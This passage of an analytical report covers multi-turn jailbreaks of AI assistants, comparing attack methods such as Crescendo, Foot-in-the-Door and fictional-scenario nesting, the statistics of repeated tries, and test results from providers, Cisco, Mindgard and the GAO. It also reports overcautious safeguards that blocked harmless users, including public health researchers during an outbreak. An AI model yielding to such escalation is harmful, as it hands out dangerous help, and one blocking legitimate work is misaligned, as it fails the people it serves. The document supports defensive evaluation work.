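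ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat if the user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Microsoft's turn limits on Bing ended every long chat, including harmless ones. OpenAI's approach affects far fewer people, but the software has to recognise a fixation correctly, and it could wrongly flag a crime writer who returns to the same murder for weeks.

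In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents this mainly as a precaution in case AI models have a welfare of their own, which the company is highly uncertain about. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of "apparent distress" when users persisted with them. Anthropic thought that letting the model leave such conversations had little downside.

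Claude may end a chat only after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or if the user asks it to. Anthropic tells it not to end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. In Lawfare, the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman (2025) object to the welfare argument because they think ending a conversation could be akin to unintended suicide for the model.

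The feature is a weak defence against jailbreaks because the user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic allows this so that people don't lose long conversations that matter to them.

The two companies' rules could also lead to opposite responses when a user talks repeatedly about hurting someone. ChatGPT may end the chat, while Claude should stay if the danger seems imminent. Ending the chat stops the assistant from encouraging the user or giving them information they could use to hurt someone. Staying gives the assistant another chance to calm the user down, but it could also say something harmful. Neither company has published evidence about which response leads to less violence.

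### When an innocent user looks suspicious

People with harmless reasons for their questions could still produce the warning signs that OpenAI's systems look for. A novelist may describe a killer's anger in one chat and research police procedure in the next. A historian may ask about dozens of attacks, and someone who has recovered from a crisis may want to talk about it. If a record lasts between chats, a mistake in one can also affect later ones.

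Suppose a novelist has 20 chats in a month, and each has a 2% chance of producing a mistaken safety summary. The chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. A mistake would affect only one conversation if the software considered each chat separately, but if it kept the summary for a month, ChatGPT might answer the novelist's questions too cautiously for weeks, and the novelist might not know why.

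OpenAI's evidence on this point is limited. Users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without safety summaries, but the company tested this on everyday chats, most of which would never involve violence or self-harm. The result therefore gives little reassurance to people who write about those subjects. A more useful test would measure whether the summaries change how often ChatGPT refuses novelists, researchers and people seeking help.

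Activation capping could cause a similar problem for fiction. In the test with the dishonest broker, the capped model still played the role but refused unethical requests or offered ethical alternatives. This is safer if the user wants real advice, but a novelist would get a villain too honest to be believable. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular author's voice also moved models away from the assistant end. None of their four capability tests measured creative writing.

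Overly guarded answers may do the most harm to people seeking help. If someone mentions suicidal thoughts and then gets guarded answers to unrelated questions, they may hide those thoughts next time, leaving the assistant with less information when it matters. OpenAI tries to avoid this by using a summary only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern.

A summary could even help the novelist if it recorded that the earlier violence was part of a story. But an attacker could also claim to be writing a novel, so the software can't treat the explanation as proof. It could still allow ordinary questions about plot and character, and reserve extra caution for details that would be useful outside the story. Writers would still get nearly everything they need for most novels.

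Remembering warning signs is easiest to justify when the possible harm is severe and the extra caution is mild and temporary. Using them to end chats or pause accounts automatically is harder to justify, because a mistake could cut off someone asking for help. OpenAI could reduce that risk by letting users see and correct their safety summaries, but this would also show attackers what its software had detected.

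## 2025 to 2026: does the conversation matter, or the number of attempts?

Suppose a customer gets 40% off from the shoe shop's bot after sending 20 messages. The earlier messages may have changed how the bot responded to the last one, or the customer may simply have had 20 chances to find wording that worked. Researchers disagree about how much each of these effects contributes to the success of multi-turn jailbreaks.

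Some researchers treat conversation as a distinct weakness, because context changes what a model will do. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reported that prompts with identical content could get different results depending on how the attacker structured them. Better protection against single messages did not guarantee protection against conversations. Others think much of the measured advantage of conversational attacks comes from having more tries, as the 2025 paper *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* argues. An attack that runs for ten turns, rewords refused messages and starts again after a failure can send dozens of messages, and it may well beat a single message for that reason alone.

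### At least one success in many tries

If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The term $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that every try fails. With $p$ at 2% and 50 tries, it is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one success. The increase from 2% to 64% comes from the number of tries, not from a better method.

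Repeating a harmful request takes no skill, and it can be enough to get an answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2 without any jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none got a harmful answer. When they sent each one 100 times, with the randomness at the software's default setting, a model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them. An informal check by one of the researchers put the figure at about 42%. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and had no filters around it in this test, so the numbers don't apply to a current assistant, but they show that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

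The formula also applies to many people trying once each. If an assistant fails once in a million attempts and 10 million people make one attempt, the chance of at least one failure is about 99.995%. A tester who made 3,000 attempts before launch would have had a 0.3% chance of seeing a failure. Each user's chance of success is tiny, so the danger depends on how much harm one success can do. A shop loses very little if one customer gets cheap shoes, but one person with usable instructions for a weapon could do enormous harm.

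### Why tries are not independent

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but models refuse some requests far more reliably than others. The next table shows three sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 2% per try.

| Chance of success on each try | Requests that succeed within 50 tries |
|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 64% |
| 4% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 44% |
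| 100% for 2 requests in 100, 0% for the rest | 2% |

Using the average rate in the formula therefore overestimates success whenever some requests are harder than others. For example, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the scripted conversations in *MultiBreak*, a large test set, against GPT-4.1-mini and found that 74.8% worked on the first try and 88.4% within ten. If every conversation had a 74.8% chance on each try, only about one in a million would fail ten times in a row, but nearly 12% did.

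*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found a similar slowdown, with much of the rise coming in the move from a few tries to a moderate number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own chance of success and derive an estimate for large numbers of tries:

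$$S_N \approx 1 - (1 - S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $S_n$ is the share of requests that succeed within $n$ tries, $N$ is a larger number of tries, and $\alpha$ is lower when more requests are very hard. If 60% succeed within 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 tries is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.1^{0.4}$, or 84%. The simple formula predicts 99.99%. When Feng and colleagues used 100 tries to predict the result of 1,000, their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

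Attempts can also affect one another. In a single chat, a refusal stays in the context and may make the next refusal more likely. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance next time, which the formula ignores. A provider that notices the failed attempts may close the account before the 50th.

### Five attacks with the same budget

MT-JailBench (Zhang et al., May 2026) compares five attacks using the same 159 harmful requests. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the model's last reply. Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door and ActorBreaker plan their messages in advance and reword them if necessary.

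The researchers first ran each attack with its published settings, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then limited all five attacks to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter test in which three judges had to agree. The table shows success rates on GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced.

| Attack | Published budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Published budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
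|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rose from last place to second, and Foot-in-the-Door fell from second place to last. Chain of Attack scored 35 points lower with fewer attempts, so extra attempts accounted for much of its original score. Foot-in-the-Door's score depended far more on the judge than on the number of attempts. The attack with the highest published score was not the most dangerous.

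With the small budget and three judges, Crescendo and X-Teaming took the top two places on all four models in the comparison. This suggests that reacting to the model's replies helps. But an attacker who sends single messages in separate chats can also learn from each reply, so the result doesn't show that the messages have to be in one conversation.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether an attacker needs many different plans. They ran Crescendo's fixed plan up to 15 times, relying on randomness to vary the wording, and compared it with X-Teaming, which used a new plan for each run. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming improved more slowly but eventually reached about the same rate. The messages from X-Teaming's different plans also became almost as similar to one another as Crescendo's once the conversations were under way.

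The experiment shows that 15 attempts at one plan can match 15 different plans, which supports the view that repeated attempts can be as effective as more elaborate methods. However, each attempt was a whole conversation, so the experiment didn't test whether single messages would have worked as well.

*David vs. Goliath* (2026) did make that comparison. Its researchers trained one AI model to manipulate another that could use software tools, rewarding the attacker when it succeeded. On the hardest tasks, the attacker's success rate peaked at 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three turns. In both cases it learned to write short prompts of about 70 tokens. But three turns leave little room for gradual escalation, and the attacker had already made many attempts during training.

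### What the conversation adds

MultiBreak provides evidence that the conversation matters. It contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. Song and colleagues compared these with single-message attacks on the same aims and found that the advantage of conversation grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single messages had worked least well, using six turns raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

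Both sides got one try in this test, but the comparison was uneven because the conversations had already been through many tries before it began. To build MultiBreak, the researchers generated several conversations for each aim and tested them on four models. They kept those that succeeded in at least 75% of the checks and rewrote some of the others until they passed. The single-message attacks came from a different program and did not go through this selection.

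The conversations also worked on models that Song and colleagues had not used to choose them, so the result was not just a fluke of selection. But to show that the extra turns caused the improvement, the researchers would have needed to select the single messages just as carefully. Choosing the categories where single messages were weakest also tends to produce a large gap between single messages and conversations.

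A smaller test with 50 new aims avoided some of these problems. The researchers' program, with no further training, turned the original single-message requests into conversations.

| Model | Single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gains were 3 to 13 points at two to six turns, and on Llama the longer conversations did worse than the shorter ones. Conversation seems to help here, but by much less than the headline figure.

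The August 2026 review by Li and colleagues provides better evidence. It found that gradual escalation far outperformed repeating a request. But the repeated requests were all made in the same chat, where earlier refusals remained in the context, and a user who opened a new chat each time might have done better. The escalation method was also Foot-in-the-Door, the attack whose score fell most under Zhang and colleagues' stricter judging. A lenient judge can still mark a plain refusal as a failure, but may count a long, relevant answer that omits the harmful part as a success, so lenient judging could exaggerate the benefit of escalation.

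The review's experiment on question order is more convincing because every version had the same number of turns, so extra tries can't explain why steady escalation did best on most of the models. The Crescendo paper's measurements on Llama 2 also suggest that context has its own effect, since an earlier exchange made compliance far more likely without any retries.

Li and colleagues also tested the two explanations separately within a single attack, ActorAttack, which is similar to ActorBreaker. It approaches a subject from several directions and builds up to the request along each one. Adding directions gave it more attempts and raised its success rate, but the gains gradually levelled off. Removing the build-up substantially reduced success on all three models tested. Both the number of attempts and the conversational build-up contributed, and the build-up appeared to matter more.

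### Removing the start of the conversation

If earlier messages matter, an attack should fail without them. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this on successful conversations from two automated attacks. They removed messages from the beginning, sent the rest unchanged in a new chat, and let the model write fresh replies. They then looked for the shortest remaining sequence that reached about the same harmfulness score as the original.

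More than half of the successful two-message attacks also worked with the second message alone. In a larger test of 111 successful five-message attacks, an average of 51% of the messages, or between two and three, were enough for the attack to work.

These results weaken the claim that attacks depend on a long build-up, but they don't show that one message is enough for a typical attack. The removed messages may have helped the attacker work out what to ask later. Since the researchers tried several lengths and took the shortest that worked, some short versions may have succeeded by luck.

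A more decisive experiment would give an attacker 20 messages for each harmful request, with the same model and judge throughout, and compare three ways of using them:

1. The attacker sends each message in a new chat and can learn from every reply.
2. The attacker holds four conversations of five messages each.
3. The attacker holds the same four conversations, but software removes the earlier turns before the model reads the last message. The attacker rewords that message so that it makes sense alone.

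If separate messages did as well as conversations, the number of tries would explain the advantage. If conversations did better than both alternatives, the context would have an effect that extra tries could not produce. This test would be hard for conversations to pass, because most messages in a gradual attack only prepare for the final request, so four conversations might contain only four real chances of success, against 20 in the separate chats.

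### What this means for defence

If jailbreaks succeed mainly because of what came earlier in the conversation, a provider should train models to refuse harmful requests even late in a conversation and use classifiers that read the whole exchange. If they succeed mainly because people try many times, the provider should limit how often a person can make similar requests, including in new chats.

In the earlier example, a user with a 2% chance per try has a 64% chance of success within 50 tries. Stopping them after five tries reduces this to about 10%. Cutting the chance per try tenfold, to $p$ = 0.2%, has almost the same effect even if the user makes all 50 tries.

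A limit of five tries doesn't stop 50 customers who each try once, or one person with 50 accounts the provider can't connect. Making each try less likely to succeed helps in both cases. Where one success could be disastrous, a provider therefore needs to lower the success rate of each try, and the evidence on context suggests that this includes checking conversations. Limits on retries are still worthwhile because they are easy to implement and work against someone who has no particular method.

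A provider could also reduce the randomness in a model's replies so that repeating a message usually produces the same refusal, but this may not help much. When Song and colleagues set the randomness to zero for a sample of MultiBreak conversations, the success rate on GPT-4.1-mini still rose from 69% on one try to 83% within ten tries. Rewording the message would also get around this measure.

Retry limits can inconvenience honest customers too. Someone who asks the shoe shop's bot about a refund five times may not have received a clear answer. Passing the chat to an employee at that point would help this customer and stop someone who keeps trying to get a discount from the bot.

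### What a test report must state

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often draw conclusions about safety from success rates that are not comparable. To tell whether two rates are comparable, a reader needs at least the following details from each report, shown here for a test of the shoe shop's bot.

| Detail | Example | Why it matters |
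|---|---|---|
| Maximum turns | Ten per conversation | More turns allow more escalation |
| Retries | Three rewordings of each message | Each one is another chance |
| Resets | Four fresh starts after the first chat | A new chat removes earlier refusals |
| Judge | Success means a valid code for more than 10% off | A lenient judge may count a vague promise |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first success | The test ends on the most favourable reply |

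The figure of ten turns leaves out most of the attacker's effort. With an original message and three rewordings per turn, across five chats, the attacker could send $10 \times 4 \times 5 = 200$ messages for each request. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack that rewrote prompts led another by 32 percentage points. When the researchers limited both to five answers and cut the prompt-rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, the prompt-rewriting attack trailed by 50 points.

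The choice of judge can change the result even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into less widely used languages and counted a success whenever the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The success rate was 96% by this measure, but 2.7% when a model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing. For one of the tested models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English. A report should therefore include the judge's instructions and the score that counts as a success, and compare a sample of the judge's decisions with human decisions.

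A judge's mistakes matter more when an attack stops at the first success. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, and those mistakes are independent, 50 harmless replies have a 39% chance of producing at least one false success. A second judge, preferably one that did not guide the attack, could check the reply that was counted as a success.

A report also has to explain what it counts as a success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) notes that trying a prompt once can't show whether it works one time in ten or every time. It proposes counting a prompt as successful only if it works on every repeat. This is useful for measuring how reliable a shared jailbreak would be, but a provider worried about a single dangerous answer needs to know how often at least one try succeeds. A report can give both figures.

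In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call on researchers to set the number of attempts before testing, so that they can't keep going until an attack looks strong or stop while a defence still looks good. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend showing how success changes as the number of tries increases. They suggest testing the plain request with as many tries as the attack, since the attack's method has added nothing if asking plainly 200 times works as often as a 200-message attack.

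## 2025 to 2026: how developers, outsiders and governments test assistants

Before releasing a model, a provider attacks it to decide whether it is safe enough for the public. Outside researchers and governments later attack the finished product, and their results often look worse than the provider's.

### Testing before release

Expert red teamers usually start with a list of outputs the model should never give and try to elicit them, taking as many turns as they need. They can invent tactics, as Microsoft's researchers did with Crescendo, but they are slow. Successful attacks in Scale AI's 2024 study took about 15 minutes each, so one person could complete about 30 a day at that pace.

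Providers therefore also use a model as the attacker, like the one in Crescendomation, which wrote each message after reading the last reply. Software can run thousands of these conversations overnight, and the provider can train the next model on the attacks that succeeded. But the new model may then learn to resist that attacker's tactics without getting much better at resisting other attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a partial solution. (A system card is a provider's description of a new model and its safety tests.) For half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI used an attacker that had produced none of the training data. The attackers in its multi-turn tests were also new to the model, and quite different from the ones in training.

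Another method is to replay old attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Software developers call this regression testing because it looks for problems that have come back. Fullpath could do the same with its record of thousands of attempts on the Chevrolet bot. In multi-turn attacks, the recorded messages don't always fit a new model's replies, so an attacker model may have to write new ones towards the old goal.

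Providers also pay outsiders to report jailbreaks privately, through programmes known as bug bounties. Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks of its classifiers have already produced several. A bounty brings in people with different ideas, but a lack of reports can be hard to interpret. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the version with stricter safeguards. How reassuring this is depends on how hard people tried. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate $p$ that is still reasonably plausible comes from

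$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 0.05 means that a higher success rate would have produced this run of failures less than one time in 20. After 3,000 failed attempts, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. The calculation covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried, and a new kind could succeed more often.

A model could pass all of these tests by refusing everything, so the provider also needs a set of harmless conversations that resemble the attacks. For the shoe shop, this set should include a conversation in which the employee drafts an apology with a 40% discount as a template for answering complaints. OpenAI plots how often each model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. It reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures and was less likely to add judgmental warnings to harmless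 answers.

### What OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, an attacker model probes Astra and changes its strategy based on the replies. A judge then scores each reply by whether it could meaningfully help someone carry out the harmful request.

The model passes on a request only if every one of the attacker's $n$ attempts fails:

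$$D_n = \frac{\text{requests on which all } n \text{ attempts fail}}{\text{all requests}}$$

In a test of 200 requests, if the attacker succeeds on 10 at the first attempt, $D_1$ is 95%. If it has succeeded on 60 by the 20th attempt, $D_{20}$ is 70%. This measure is much stricter than an average over single attempts. OpenAI plots $D_n$ for different numbers of attempts and reports that Astra did better than earlier models.

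OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test of jailbreaks aimed at cybersecurity, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but someone who tried a dozen such prompts on Astra would still expect about one to work.

Comparisons with older models can exaggerate progress if the provider chose attacks because they beat the older model. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each resists a different half of 100 attacks. If the provider keeps only the 50 attacks that beat the first model, the first will score 0% and the second 100%. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its fixed jailbreak test. Attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score lower. Testing each model with an attacker that adapts to it is fairer, which is one reason to give the multi-turn results more weight.

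OpenAI also tests its models on conversations in which no single message reveals that the user may be planning violence or self-harm. It ran these tests with and without information from the user's earlier chats, and Astra did better than Sol on every set. In a separate test, simulated users held long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and changed direction depending on Astra's replies. Astra again did better than Sol.

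For these long conversations, OpenAI measures the share of the assistant's messages that follow its rules. This can hide how many people receive a harmful reply. If 100 conversations have 20 replies each, and 20 of them contain one harmful reply, the score is 99% by message but 80% by conversation. A vulnerable user needs every reply to be safe, so it would be better for providers to publish both numbers.

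OpenAI also tests whether a user can override instructions from the provider or the deploying company, for example by telling the bot that the 10% limit no longer applies. This matters more to the shoe shop. Astra resisted 99.99% of these attacks, a score so high that the test can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. The score does not guarantee that a deployed assistant will follow its instructions. The attacks came from an automated program, and a customer who slowly builds a case for an exception may never openly contradict the system prompt.

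OpenAI also reports prompt injection results from an outside company, Gray Swan. Using 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol. These estimates are more informative than a refusal rate for single messages because they show how much persistence helps.

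OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect ChatGPT. These tests show how much the refusal training contributes, and the company says its other safeguards make jailbreaks much harder. But testing one layer can't show how well the layers work together, because several may miss the same attacks. The jailbreak researcher Robey, in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, recommends several overlapping defences that work differently, which would make them less likely to miss the same attacks.

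The level of protection can also depend on the account. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A tester who keeps using one account might see the model become stricter, an effect that someone who opens a new account for every attempt would never see. A test report should therefore state how many accounts the tester used.

### What Anthropic found with Claude

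Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Testing Mythos therefore reveals more about the model itself, and testing Fable reveals more about what the public can obtain.

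The previous version, Mythos 5.1, did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns and rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. But it gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A newer model is therefore not always safer in every respect, even when its developer tests it extensively. In the card for Sonnet 5, a smaller model, Anthropic said it had updated its multi-turn tests to keep pace with attackers' methods. Such updates keep the tests relevant but make scores from different years harder to compare.

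Some improvements come from the system prompt. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its website, claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that some of their replies on child safety needed improvement. Updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely addressed these problems.

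In Anthropic's tests, instructions in the system prompt made Claude's replies safer. Those instructions help people who use claude.ai, but a company that builds a bot on the same model writes its own system prompt. A shoe shop's bot, for example, may lack those instructions when a customer mentions suicide. Companies should therefore test their own version of the assistant, including in conversations unrelated to their business.

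It is also unclear what score would count as a failure. Reviewing the newest card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but asked what result would have triggered it. His question is about the model's capabilities, but it applies equally to jailbreak tests, because a provider that chooses the pass mark after reading the results will find it easier to release the model.

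### When harmless users fail the test

A model can show low refusal rates in its provider's tests and still block too many harmless requests from real users. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 very rarely refused unnecessarily in tests of its general usage rules, user wellbeing and bias. But by August 2026, the company had decided that the model's separate biology safeguards were blocking too many harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced biology blocks by about 85%, while still blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone cause harm.

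If the safeguards had been blocking 1,000 requests a day, they would now block about 150. A cut this large suggests that a large share of the blocked requests were harmless biology questions. Some of the 850 may not have been blocked by mistake, though, because Anthropic may also have decided to accept slightly more risk.

Mistakenly blocking a user can be dangerous. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude blocked researchers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. Health workers in an outbreak ask about the same subjects that a biology classifier is built to detect. A provider could have public health specialists write realistic conversations based on past outbreaks and add these to its test set of harmless conversations.

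### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025 it reported that it had found one in every system it had tested, but that finding them was getting harder. For requests about biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

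Manufacturers rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes they resist someone with tools. This kind of measure does not depend on a list of test prompts, which attackers would not limit themselves to. It also shows how much work a defence adds for attackers, even if it eventually fails.

Seven hours is still less than a working day, and it covers only the first discovery of a jailbreak, which other people can then copy. As attacker models improve, an expert may need fewer hours because software does most of the searching. A useful report would give the expert's time, the computing cost and the number of messages separately.

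### Outside tests by Cisco and Mindgard

In July 2026, researchers at Cisco reported obtaining information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Constantin, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the researchers gradually steered the conversations around the models' restrictions. The success rate reached 88%, and no model resisted every attack.

In Anthropic's own tests, by contrast, people made 198,000 attempts to get past its latest classifiers and found one high-risk jailbreak. Much of the gap is probably due to how the tests defined success. Anthropic required detailed answers to most of its weapons questions, whereas "information about biological weapons" could mean anything from a textbook explanation to practical instructions, and only the instructions would be a serious failure. The 88% was also the highest rate, so it doesn't describe the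 average model.

Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits commercially if customers think the built-in safeguards are weak. Its judge and test requests therefore deserve careful examination, though providers have the opposite incentive when they report their own results. Cisco's finding that five turns can be enough is quite believable, because Crescendo usually needed fewer than five on 2024 models.

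A month earlier, the BBC had reported on a test of ChatGPT by Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) summarises the findings. The researchers took simple prompts that people had been using to make humorous pictures and changed them with small, innocent-looking instructions. ChatGPT then produced sexual and graphically violent images that its rules prohibit. The researchers warned that people could use the method to make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent.

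OpenAI said it had investigated the trend and added safeguards "against this type of prompt". Such a fix may work well against the original wording but poorly against variations. After OpenAI's November 2023 update, for example, typos and paraphrasing revived some blocked jailbreaks. Mindgard's attack started from a joke format that was already popular, so simply blocking the format would also frustrate many people who used it for jokes. A tester would need to try both new variations of the attack and a sample of the harmless originals to find out whether the fix worked.

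### The US government's covert test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested four assistants in spring 2026. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, one involving an explosive device and the other an attack on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO identified the four most popular platforms from usage statistics and randomly assigned each to a scenario. GAO's published results refer to them only as Platforms A to D.

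All four produced a feasible plan, each in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which the agency released to the public on 18 November. GAO checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The plans contained no new information, but GAO said the assistants could combine existing information into a workable plan within hours, which would otherwise take weeks or months.

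In every test, GAO's prompts triggered a safeguard response, such as a refusal, the removal of information or the suspension of an account. The investigators used common techniques to get around these obstacles, so they could continue even after the providers' systems had detected something. This is a different weakness from the one in many laboratory studies, where the safeguard never detects the attack.

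This makes the response to a first warning especially important. Someone who triggers several safeguards over a few hours gives the provider repeated chances to investigate, but a human reviewer who opens the case the next morning would be too late to prevent a plan that took less than 12 hours. A provider could respond faster by automatically applying stricter rules to the rest of the conversation and to any new account it can link to the same person. Astra's stricter setting for flagged users is one example, although OpenAI introduced Astra after GAO's test.

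GAO's results are strong evidence that determined testers could get past the safeguards on all four platforms, but they are less useful for estimating how often testers would succeed. Even if each test had only a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed about one time in 20 ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$). The results also can't show which assistant was safest. GAO tested each platform with only one of the two scenarios, so testers might have obtained a plan more easily on one platform because its scenario was easier rather than because its safeguards were weaker.

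GAO's tests also reveal very little about typical users. Most people never ask for an attack plan, and someone who asks out of curiosity may well stop after a refusal or a suspended account. GAO's investigators had a specific goal, a reason to persist and no fear of arrest. The agency notes that the time needed could vary with the subject and the user's experience. But the investigators used common techniques, which suggests that a determined person wouldn't have to invent a new jailbreak.

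The Wall Street Journal report that covered Cisco's test also offers some evidence about ordinary use. Constantin reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade in summer 2025, and that biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate". These users may have included crime writers, worried parents and people who had just watched a documentary, so the questions alone don't show how many users, if any, intended harm.

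To carry out an attack, someone with a feasible plan would also need materials, practical skill and enough luck to avoid detection. The information already existed elsewhere, so the danger the assistant adds depends on how much it reduces the time and expertise needed. GAO could measure this more directly by giving the same scenario to two groups, one with an assistant and the other with only a search engine, and asking experts to compare their plans without knowing which group wrote them.

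Company officials generally told GAO they would keep improving safety. Since the test, OpenAI has released Astra and Anthropic has released Fable 5.2, so the results don't directly describe either one. GAO could repeat the test with both scenarios on every platform and record the number of accounts, messages and triggered safeguards each time. This would show whether new safeguards had added hours to the task or only changed which technique worked.

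### A disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

Governments can also act on a jailbreak before experts agree whether it is dangerous. On 12 June 2026, users lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. That month, Willison followed a dispute over a White House report on a jailbreak of Fable. Anthropic had given a copy of the report to the cybersecurity expert Katie Moussouris, who said the company was not paying her, and asked for her opinion.

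The dispute was about whether the prompts had obtained anything the model should have refused to provide. Willison quotes an argument that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests to find a flaw in software, fix it and test the result, which security teams do every day. An attacker also needs to find the flaw, but a model that refused to look for flaws would be worse at repairing them. Willison worried that officials without technical knowledge were ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code.

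The shoe shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. A manager might ask the bot how customers could abuse the shop's discount rules in order to close the loopholes, but a dishonest customer could ask the same question. If a tester counts the answer as a successful jailbreak, the bot fails the test for giving an answer that the manager may find very useful.

Anthropic later allowed more of this work. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said the model could look for vulnerabilities in source code, which people write, at every level of access. Anthropic would still block searches in compiled programs, which computers run, because attackers use those searches more often. The distinction is sensible, since defenders usually have their own source code, which attackers often lack. However, attackers can also read the source code of open-source programs.

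Changes like this also affect test scores. An answer that counted as a jailbreak in June might be permitted a few months later, so the jailbreak success rate could fall even if the model behaved the same. OpenAI warns that its rules, judges and test sets change over time, and that readers generally should not compare scores from older system cards directly with new ones. To measure progress, a provider would have to run old and new models through the same test under the same rules.

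### What happens to a reported jailbreak

Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. If a flaw affects several companies, an organisation such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can pass on the report and publish a notice. CERT/CC did this for two jailbreaks in April 2025, in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. In one, called Inception, the user asked the assistant to imagine a fictional scenario and then moved to a second scenario in which the safeguards seemed not to apply.

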